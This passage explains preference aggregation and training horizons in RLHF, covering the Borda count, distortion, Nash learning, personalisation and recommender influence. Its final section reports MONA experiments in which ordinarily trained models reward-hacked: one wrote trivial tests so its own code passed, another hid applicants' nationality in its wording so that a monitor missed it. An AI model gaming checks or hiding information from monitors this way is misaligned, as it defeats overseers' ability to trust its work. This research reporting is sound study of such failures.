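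Someone can consistently say that clip A had the better immediate outcome and clip B showed better decisions, because these are different questions about the same rewards. The delivery experiments therefore don't require the stronger conclusion that labels are survey answers that may have no stable preference behind them. If the labels differ because the questions do, partial return and regret describe ways of collecting labels, and either can be correct for a given group of annotators and a given question. A developer who changes the question without changing the learning method may then change what the system optimises, even if nobody's goals have changed.

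Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately collect both kinds of label. In the lottery example, consistent annotators who judge by partial return would show that winning is better than not playing and losing is worse, but not whether a ticket is worth buying. Annotators who judge by regret would show that buying one isn't worthwhile, but would be indifferent between a winning ticket and a losing one.

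## How comparisons from many people are added up

Every participant in the delivery experiments had the same reward function, so their labels differed only because they judged the clips differently. Annotators for a language model differ in what they want as well as in how they judge. Developers usually fit one reward model to everybody's labels, so each label acts as a vote on what the model should reward.

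Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins when a random annotator compares two of them.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B has the highest total because everybody prefers it to C. An answer's total is called its *Borda count*, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who advocated choosing winners by this total in the eighteenth century.

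A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks the answers by their totals. It scores B about 0.5 points above A and C about 1 point below A, so it predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF's best policy gives answer B more than 99% of the time.

If annotators had never seen C, A would have won by 0.55 to 0.45, even though nobody's preference between A and B would have been different.

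### Why a Bradley-Terry fit follows the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this happens in general. It studies *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and when they gave each label.

Let $p(a,b)$ be the probability that a random label prefers option $a$ to option $b$, averaged over the hidden context. The theorem states that the learned reward $\hat r$ ranks options by Borda count:

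$$\hat r(a) > \hat r(b) \iff \sum_{c\neq a} p(a,c) > \sum_{c\neq b} p(b,c).$$

It requires unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every option its own score. The best-fitting rewards must also be finite, which a small penalty on large rewards guarantees.

The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, no small change to $\hat r(a)$ can improve the fit. Without the small penalty, setting the derivative to zero gives

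$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

The left side is the total the model predicts for option $a$, and the right side is its actual total. The model can get every pair wrong as long as it gets each total right. In the example, it predicts that A beats B 37% of the time and C 73% of the time, which adds up to the correct 1.10. Raising an option's reward raises its predicted chance against every rival, so an option with a higher actual total needs a higher reward. This is still true with the penalty, which adds a term that also rises with $\hat r(a)$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

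Halpern and colleagues also state the theorem for pairs that aren't uniformly random. If the developer draws both answers in each pair from some distribution, an answer's Borda count is its chance of beating an answer drawn from that distribution. Suppose A and B are equally common in the comparisons and C makes up a share $q$ of the answers drawn. If an answer drawn against itself counts as a tie, B's count exceeds A's by $0.5q-0.05$, so B wins if C makes up more than 10% of the answers and A wins if C makes up less. The objective therefore depends on which answers the developer had people compare, and how often.

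This is a problem because language models write most of the answers that people compare. A model may phrase C in twenty slightly different ways, and each version adds to C's share. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

Processing the labels can change the voting rule too. Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The fit then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat by majority, which is the *Copeland rule*. In the example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins.

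Real reward models can't score each answer independently, so they can produce worse results than any standard voting rule allows. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even if every annotator prefers the other.

### When the vote matches average utility

A natural alternative is to rank answers by *utility*, meaning how much each is worth to a person, averaged over everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count gives the same ranking if people's utilities differ from the average only by random noise. The noise must be independent between answers and have the same distribution for each, and small differences in average utility must affect how often people prefer an answer. These conditions are plausible when annotators broadly agree and sometimes make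 mistakes.

The condition fails when one answer matters much more to some people than to others. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The average gain is $0.2\times20-0.8\times1=3.2$ points, but 80% of the labels are against including it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

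Changing the voting rule wouldn't solve this problem, because the comparisons don't contain enough information. The A, B and C rankings above fit both of these populations:

| Population | The 55% group's utilities for A, B, C | The 45% group's utilities for A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is nearly everyone's ideal | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 9 | 5.5 | 9.45 |
| Only the 55% group cares much | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 5.5 | 1.45 |

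If people always choose the answer they prefer, both populations give identical labels, so no method that uses only the labels can select B for the first population and A for the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every such method must misrank some options for some population.

Noisy choices give some information about how strongly people feel, but not enough. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who prefers an answer by 5 points chooses it 99.3% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 10 points chooses it 99.995% of the time. The two people's labels look almost the same, even though the second person cares twice as much.

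### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility this can lose. They scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and assume each person chooses between answers by the Boltzmann formula with rationality coefficient $\kappa$. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. If the distortion is 3, users might get only a third of the achievable average utility.

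With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible answers, even with unlimited people. If people choose their favourite answer over their least favourite 99% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

A small group with strong preferences produces this loss. Suppose 10% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 90% value it at 0 and all others at 0.048. At $\kappa=4.6$, the large group's weak preferences balance the small group's strong ones, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.1 and the others about 0.043, but nothing in the labels identifies it.

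Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF puts all its probability on the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion in this case is at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, and grows no faster than $\kappa^2$. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the upper limit to twice the bound above, or 4.69 at $\kappa=4.6$. In this analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because both reach the same optimum.

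Keeping the policy close to the starting model can make the distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, X, Y and Z. Suppose $\kappa=4.6$ and 96% of people value Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 4% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve Z, which usually wins. Y wins 4.9% of its comparisons with Z, and X wins 4.6% of its own comparisons with Z, so Y gets a slightly higher reward than X.

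This matters only when the policy can't switch to Z. Suppose the starting model almost never produces Z and produces X and Y about equally often. The limit on the KL divergence then restricts the policy to X and Y, and RLHF selects Y, which has an average utility of 0.04, compared with 0.21 for X. The ratio between the two utilities grows exponentially with $\kappa$, and is about 500 for similar numbers at $\kappa=10$.

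The example relies on annotators comparing answers that the starting model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared answers come from the starting model, and Alipour and Goyal expect RLHF to do better in that case. If the developer chooses which answers to pair instead of drawing each independently, the distortion can be unlimited at any $\kappa$.

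### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids fitting a single reward to each answer. It learns how often people prefer one answer to another and looks for a policy that does well against every rival:

$$\pi_{\text{Nash}}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a random person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In practice, the policy trains against versions of itself. As *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes, the resulting policy wins at least half the time against any other single policy.

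In the opening example, the Nash policy always gives A, because A beats the other two answers. Sometimes no answer beats both of the others. If three equal groups rank the answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Nash policy then gives each answer a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, 2.34 at $\kappa=4.6$, whatever the starting model, the KL limit or the choice of pairs. The learned policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the allowed policy with the highest average utility, which limits how far its own average utility can fall below that policy's. RLHF has no such guarantee, because its rewards may reflect comparisons with answers that the policy can't give.

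A method with a better worst case can still do worse for some populations. In the first population in the table of utilities, Nash learning gives everyone A, which is the last choice of 45% of people and has an average utility of 5.5. The Borda count gives everyone B, which has an average utility of 9.45.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) found a similar problem with real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They trained policies on one simulated comparison per person, then used the ratings to measure average utility within six overlapping groups, such as people with children. Nash learning raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. In its worst group, its distortion averaged 1.28, compared with 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random.

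### Learning how much people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. The probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

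where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The spread needn't shrink as the data grow, because it represents disagreement between labels.

They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer.

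| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (ten reward levels), average reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (ten reward levels), cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version scores each reply by the bottom 1% of its reward distribution. Harmful but helpful replies get low scores because they do well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness. The improvement comes from this caution, since the same model does worse than the standard model when it scores replies by average reward.

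But a cautious chatbot effectively lets whoever likes an answer least veto it. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of users slightly dislike the information, so the bottom of its distribution is −1 and a cautious chatbot would still leave it out. Developers can use distributional learning to see where labels conflict, but they still have to decide whose preferences should count for more.

### Choosing the voting rule deliberately

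Developers could instead choose a voting rule explicitly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary comparisons are enough to apply the Copeland rule. Rules that count first choices require each person's favourite among all the answers, which pooled comparisons of two answers don't reveal. Alipour and Goyal give the Copeland rule the same upper limit on distortion as the Borda count, so that limit is no reason to prefer one over the other.

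Honesty is one of these. Under the Borda count, annotators can gain by lying. In the opening example, the 55% who want A could claim to prefer C to B. B's total would then fall from 1.45 to 0.90, C's would rise to 1.00, and A would win with 1.10. A wins if more than 35% of all annotators lie in this way.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules under which nobody benefits from lying about their preferences. One is *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. It is inefficient, because Alipour and Goyal show that its distortion grows in proportion to the number of possible answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise average utility while limiting the harm to any person or group. Limiting harm this way requires estimating each person's or group's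 preferences, so anonymous comparisons aren't enough.

### Different rewards for different people

A chatbot that talks to one person at a time can give different people different answers. Personalised reward models estimate what each person wants. Fitting a separate model to each person would take far too many labels. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes an approach that instead learns a few shared reward functions and a set of weights for each annotator. One person's reward might depend mostly on brevity and another's on detail.

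The table compares average utility in the two populations from earlier, assuming people choose consistently and the policy is not constrained to stay close to its starting model.

| Method | Answers given | B is nearly everyone's ideal | Only the 55% group cares much |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (Borda count) | B | 9.45 | 1.45 |
| Nash learning or Copeland rule | A | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Random dictatorship | A 55% of the time, B 45% | 7.28 | 3.68 |
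| Perfect personalisation | Each person's favourite | 10 | 6.4 |

Personalisation does best in both cases, but it requires labels tied to individuals and enough information about each user to apply them. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm requires only users' membership of groups that the developer has chosen in advance. It learns a policy for each group and mixes the policies of all the groups a user belongs to. It achieves the lowest possible distortion bound for every group at once, and nearly the best possible average utility for groups whose members agree. In the coffee study, it reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08. Including a group that contains 1% of users takes ten times as much total data as including one that contains 10%.

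Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Personalisation also can't settle decisions that affect several people at once, such as who receives a donated kidney, one of the cases Wojtowicz and colleagues study.

### The case for a single average

A standard argument for averaging in economics is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a society's preferences follow the axioms of expected utility, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights or a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

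*The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that average utility is the right target for a reward model that serves a varied population. If everyone gets the same policy, their average utility from it equals the expected average utility of its answers. A developer who knew each answer's average utility could put it into RLHF's usual objective without knowing anything else about how people differ. However, comparisons reveal the Borda count instead of average utility.

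Some people defend the Borda count because it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, and because it limits the influence of extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Critics reply that the rule rewards bland answers. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that it can favour a safe average answer over one that beats every other answer head-to-head.

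A single reward model is also easier to build, because developers can pool anonymous labels and don't need to know who the user is. It works best when annotators want the same thing and disagree only because they make mistakes, for example when judging whether a summary is accurate. Pooling their labels then cancels out many of the mistakes, while a personalised model might learn those mistakes as preferences.

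## How far ahead the training looks

A reward model fitted to everybody's labels scores each reply, but the developer still has to decide how many later replies count when training changes the current one. This choice is part of the objective. For example, with the same ratings, the best policy for natural Bob's recommender is to leave him alone if training counts two steps, but to convert him if it counts three.

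### One procedure with two horizons

A single training procedure can have two horizons, depending on what counts as a step. A language model writes a reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token is a step, a 300-token reply is an episode of 300 steps, and the annotator judges it after the last one. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF, read this way, to final reward, because each token can slightly change how the annotator sees the reply but only their opinion at the end counts. A flattering first sentence therefore earns reward if it makes the annotator read the rest more kindly. Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of a preference change.

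If each reply is a step, the same procedure has a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *myopic reward*. At each step $t$, it looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big],$$

with no sum over later steps. A chatbot trained in this way can still hold a long conversation, but it chooses every reply as if it were the last.

The two readings are compatible because training optimises over a whole reply but not across replies. It can reward a chatbot for building up to a persuasive last paragraph, but not for using one reply to make the user easier to please in the next.

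Training on recorded conversations doesn't necessarily lengthen the horizon. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes the common practice of treating everything before the last reply as one long prompt and optimising only that reply. The earlier replies in training come from the dataset, whereas in use the model has to continue from its own, which may look quite different.

### Three effects of a longer horizon

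Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. Some recommended one-step training because a system then gains nothing from changing how people will respond later. Others found examples of influence even with one-step training, or suggested that longer horizons could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

Lengthening a training episode makes new kinds of influence possible without removing any of the old ones. If teaching someone a difficult concept or wearing down an objection takes five steps, a system can't do it in a four-step episode, so training can't reinforce it.

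A longer horizon gives the system time to benefit from influencing people. Influencing someone often means giving up reward that the system could have earned in the meantime, and a short episode may end before the gains make up for that loss.

Finally, a longer horizon can reveal the long-term downsides of influence. Carroll and colleagues' example is clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose a trusting user gives 12 points to clickbait and 10 to honest news. After one piece of clickbait, the user is permanently disillusioned and gives 2 points to clickbait and 5 to news. The table shows what three recommenders would do over ten steps.

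| How the recommender plans | What it shows | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only the current step | Clickbait once, then news nine times | 57 |
| Looks two steps ahead, and replans at every step | News ten times | 100 |
| Plans all ten steps as one episode | News nine times, then clickbait | 102 |

At a horizon of one, the system's best choice is to show a trusting user clickbait, so even the shortest horizon doesn't rule out influence. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its tests of them succeeded.

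The last two rows reflect two meanings of "horizon" that Carroll and colleagues distinguish. One is the length of an episode, in which case the system can take into account when the episode ends, and protecting the user's trust at the last step brings no further reward. The other is planning depth, the number of steps the system looks ahead, which stays the same throughout. The recommender that looks two steps ahead always plans to show news now and clickbait next, but it makes a new plan at each step, so it keeps showing news.

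A longer horizon captures a harm only if the reward reflects it. Under initial reward, the trusting user's ratings would apply to every step, so clickbait would score 12 and news 10, and the best policy would show clickbait at any horizon. Similarly, the best policy under a one-step objective would encourage Derek to become a poet, since he wants this at the time and his later unhappiness doesn't count.

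A system may also be capable of several kinds of influence, and the horizon may affect each differently. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender whose developers lengthen the horizon to eliminate clickbait, which makes it long enough for the recommender to learn how to make users addicted. They note that we don't yet know whether current recommenders learn harmful strategies of this kind.

### A theorem about long horizons

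Carroll and colleagues prove that under real-time reward, influence that permanently raises a person's average ratings is always optimal when the horizon is long enough. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, deterministic transitions, and two cognitive states. The person starts in $\theta_0$ and moves permanently to $\theta_\Delta$ if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach.

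Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average reward per step, over an unlimited future, when the system follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s_0$ be the starting state, $s'_\Delta$ the state just after the influence, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never influence the person. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\bar r(\pi,s'_\Delta,\theta_\Delta)-\max_{\pi_0\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_0)>\varepsilon.$$

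Then every optimal policy under real-time reward influences the person once the horizon $H$ is large enough.

To prove this, Carroll and colleagues construct a policy that takes the shortest route to the influencing action and then collects the higher average reward. The steps before the influence may earn little reward, but their number is fixed, so they don't affect the long-run average. The policy's lead over any policy that never influences the person eventually exceeds $\varepsilon H$, which is positive. Because the problem is finite, a single horizon is long enough for this to hold against all such policies.

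A tiny improvement in ratings is enough. Suppose conversion were permanent and influenced Bob gave only 10.1 points per step, while natural Bob still gave 10 for inaction and −100 for the first exposure. Converting him would be best when

$$-100+10.1(H-1)>10H,$$

which means from $H=1{,}102$ onwards.

"Large enough" can therefore mean far longer than any real training episode. A discount factor can also keep the total gain from ever exceeding the initial loss. With $\gamma=0.99$, an extra 0.1 points at every later step adds up to only 9.9 points, against an initial loss of 110. Influence would be worthwhile only if $\gamma$ were above about 0.9991. The theorem uses an undiscounted sum, so it doesn't apply to every system that takes the future into account.

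### Influence that pays only at intermediate horizons

If influence doesn't keep ratings high permanently, it can become optimal and then stop being optimal as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the system's first action commits it to either influencing the person or leaving them alone. Suppose an app faces this choice about pushing daily challenges on its user. Leaving the user alone earns 1 point a day, or $H$ points over $H$ days. The challenges annoy the user for the first two days, losing 10 points each day. The user is then hooked and gives 9 points on the third day, 8 on the fourth, and so on, as the novelty wears off.

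If we number the days from $t=0$, the reward from the third day onwards is $11-t$. For $H>2$, the total is

$$-20+\sum_{t=2}^{H-1}(11-t)=-\tfrac{1}{2}H^2+\tfrac{23}{2}H-41.$$

Influence is better when this exceeds $H$, or equivalently when $-\tfrac12H^2+\tfrac{21}{2}H-41>0$. The left side equals zero at about 5.2 and 15.8, so influence is best for whole-number horizons from 6 to 15.

| Horizon $H$ | Leaving the user alone | Influencing the user |
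|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | −11 |

At $H=1$, the episode ends before the user's cognitive state can change. From the twelfth day, the challenges earn less than leaving the user alone would, but the losses don't cancel out the earlier gains until the sixteenth.

A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find that the best policy leaves the user alone at both, and might wrongly conclude that every horizon in between is safe. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the best policy influences the user at every odd horizon and leaves them alone at every even one. They think such patterns are very unlikely in practice, but the case shows that no general rule exists for extrapolating from one horizon to another.

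### One-step training on long-term metrics

A system can look short-sighted even when its objective covers a longer period. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommender in 2016, which chose videos by how much they were expected to increase watch time over the whole session. It made one choice at a time, without planning a sequence. But the watch time that follows a video depends on what the system recommends next, so a model that predicts watch time has to learn about the system's own later behaviour.

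Suppose a developer deploys a policy $\pi$, records the long-term results, trains a model to predict them, and deploys a new policy that picks the action with the highest prediction. The model estimates $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Picking the action with the highest estimate is a *policy improvement* step, a standard operation in reinforcement learning. If the developer repeats this loop and the estimates are accurate enough, the system converges to the best policy for the long-term metric.

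We can follow the loop with Bob over three steps. The first policy chooses actions at random, and each action's label is the sum of Bob's ratings from that step to the last. The table shows the predicted totals for natural Bob at the first step.

| Policy that produced the data | Predicted total for inaction | Predicted total for a conspiracy theory | What the retrained system does |
|---|---|---|---|
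| Random choice | −57.5 | −122.5 | Leaves natural Bob alone |
| The system after one retraining | 30 | 100 | Converts natural Bob |

After one retraining, the system shows conspiracy theories to users who already believe in them but not to natural users, since each group prefers this. In the next round of data, a newly converted user therefore gets two steps of content they like, so conversion looks worthwhile. The system never plans more than one action. If the label were only Bob's immediate rating, retraining would never make the system convert him.

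The argument depends on accurate predictions, which are hard to obtain. In this example, the second round of data must also include some natural users who saw a conspiracy theory at the first step, perhaps from occasional random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues add that users and content change over time, and that real recommenders often filter and reorder their choices for variety. They say nobody has yet studied how much these factors limit influence in practice.

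Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, deliberately use the same loop to train chatbots. They record a deployed chatbot's conversations and their outcomes, such as whether a customer made a purchase. They then label each reply with the discounted reward that followed it and fit a reward model to these labels. They improve the chatbot through ordinary single-reply training with this reward model, then redeploy it to collect new data.

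They prove that if a new policy $\pi'$ scores at least as well as the old policy $\pi$ in every state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big]\ge\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

then $\pi'$ earns at least as much over whole conversations. The condition says that switching to $\pi'$ for one reply and then returning to $\pi$ does no harm. Applying this to the next reply, and the one after that, shows that switching permanently does no harm either.

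The developer has to collect new conversations because $Q^\pi$ describes what happens when the old policy finishes the conversation. Repeated improvement against old data can also push the chatbot towards replies that the data doesn't cover. Even fresh data covers few alternatives if the chatbot nearly always gives the same reply. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving the chatbot randomly chosen tones and styles during data collection, but the labels then come from a different policy and need correcting.

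In six negotiation tasks, the method outperformed both single-turn and multi-turn baselines over several rounds. The other negotiator was a fixed language model, so the experiments don't show how real customers would respond. They do show that standard RLHF software can optimise a long-term objective when the reward model's labels contain long-term results, so reading the training code isn't enough to discover the horizon.

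Developers of recommender systems are still looking for suitable long-term labels. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) finds that saving items and exploring content in depth predict whether users keep returning, while heavy shallow browsing can be misleading. Users also come back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. This correlation doesn't show that lengthening a session makes people return sooner. A recommender trained on such measures would have an objective that extends beyond the current session, even if it chose one item at a time.

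### Training over whole conversations

Other researchers explicitly lengthen the horizon by having annotators or an automatic judge evaluate complete conversations. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue that people can't judge some replies without seeing what follows. For example, a seller's high opening price may look unreasonable but lead to a better final price.

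Lang and colleagues' method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), extends Nash learning from single replies to complete conversations and penalises moving away from the starting model. It credits each reply according to how it affects the chance that the complete conversation wins. They prove that MTPO converges to the Nash policy when it can store a separate probability for every reply in every state.

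In one test of MTPO, one language model taught a topic to another. The student had a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or practical work, which the teacher didn't know at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table shows how often each method's conversations won. Its MTPO results come from a variant that trains against a blend of the current policy and the starting model.

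| Comparison | Model with 770 million parameters | Model with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The single-turn version learned from comparisons of two replies at the same point in a conversation, made with instructions to consider how the replies would affect the rest of the conversation. Lang and colleagues also tried a second version, which continued the conversation from each reply and compared the endings. With another model as judge, multi-turn RLHF still won about 59% of comparisons against this second version. The researchers suggest that the labels went out of date as the policy changed, a problem that repeated data collection addresses.

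The training target was Gemini Ultra's preferences, so these results show how well each method optimised those preferences, not whether human students would learn more. In a second task, a car dealer tried to get the highest price from a simulated customer. MTPO and multi-turn RLHF, which learned from comparisons of whole conversations, reached average scores of 58.6 and 53.2, while reinforcement learning on the price itself reached 58.4. Because the objective was the dealer's revenue, a longer horizon would reward any bargaining tactic that raised it, whether or not the customer benefited.

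Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, keep a score for each reply but calculate it from simulated continuations. If $g$ is the user's goal and $R^*$ scores a whole conversation, the *multiturn-aware reward* of reply $m$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\,m,\,\text{future}\mid g)\big].$$

In the earlier holiday-planning example, immediate reward favours guessing the budget, and multiturn-aware reward favours asking about it.

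Wu and colleagues simulated the user with GPT-4o-mini and limited each simulation to a few future turns. The conversation score combined task success, a penalty for long text, and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with the original model, with and without an instruction to ask questions.

| Task and measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
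|---|---|---|---|
| Document writing: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: share of solutions that pass tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: share of correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Document writing: interactivity, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The interactivity score rose the most, but training rewarded interactivity directly, so this is weak evidence that the conversations were more useful.

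In a separate comparison on the document task, Wu and colleagues trained models with the same kinds of reward but varied how far ahead the training looked, from zero to three turns. Looking ahead generally gave better documents with less text to read, and they considered two turns a good compromise between the benefit and the extra computation. This comparison isolates the effect of the horizon, so it is better evidence for a longer one than the table, whose baselines had no such training.

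In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%, but some people complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. It also did so on about 28% of the clear ones, compared with about 10%. Training with a longer horizon rewarded asking for clarification, but the model didn't always identify when asking would help.

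More recent methods combine immediate and long-term rewards. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains models to ask questions, rewarding each question for the information gained from its answer plus an estimate of its later value. A score for the whole conversation can't show which question was useful. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains one model to play every participant in a conversation, using rewards given at the end. *MICA* (2026) trains a chatbot to provide emotional support over many turns, crediting each reply with the discounted sum of rewards from that turn onwards.

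Emotional support is meant to change how the user feels, so some influence is intended. But a reply that made the user easier to please later would also raise the same sum.

### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

A developer can also train an agent to consider only short-term reward and rely on a person to judge long-term effects. TAMER takes this approach. According to *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), it sets the discount factor to 0 and divides each piece of feedback among the agent's most recent actions, because people take a moment to respond.

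This works only if the feedback reflects the later consequences of each action. In the delivery example, an agent with $\gamma=0$ would go for the coin if it received the plain rewards, but would head for the destination if its teacher judged each move by where it led. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) found a similar problem in a 10×10 grid, where TAMER performed poorly when the feedback was only the immediate reward.

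Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use this division of labour as a safety measure. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance.

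MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward through a combination of steps that its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because they don't appear in its objective. It does have an incentive to influence the overseer's current approval.

Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. The only difference was whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

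In a programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. One reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on hidden tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

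In another task, the same type of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, such as by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its results.

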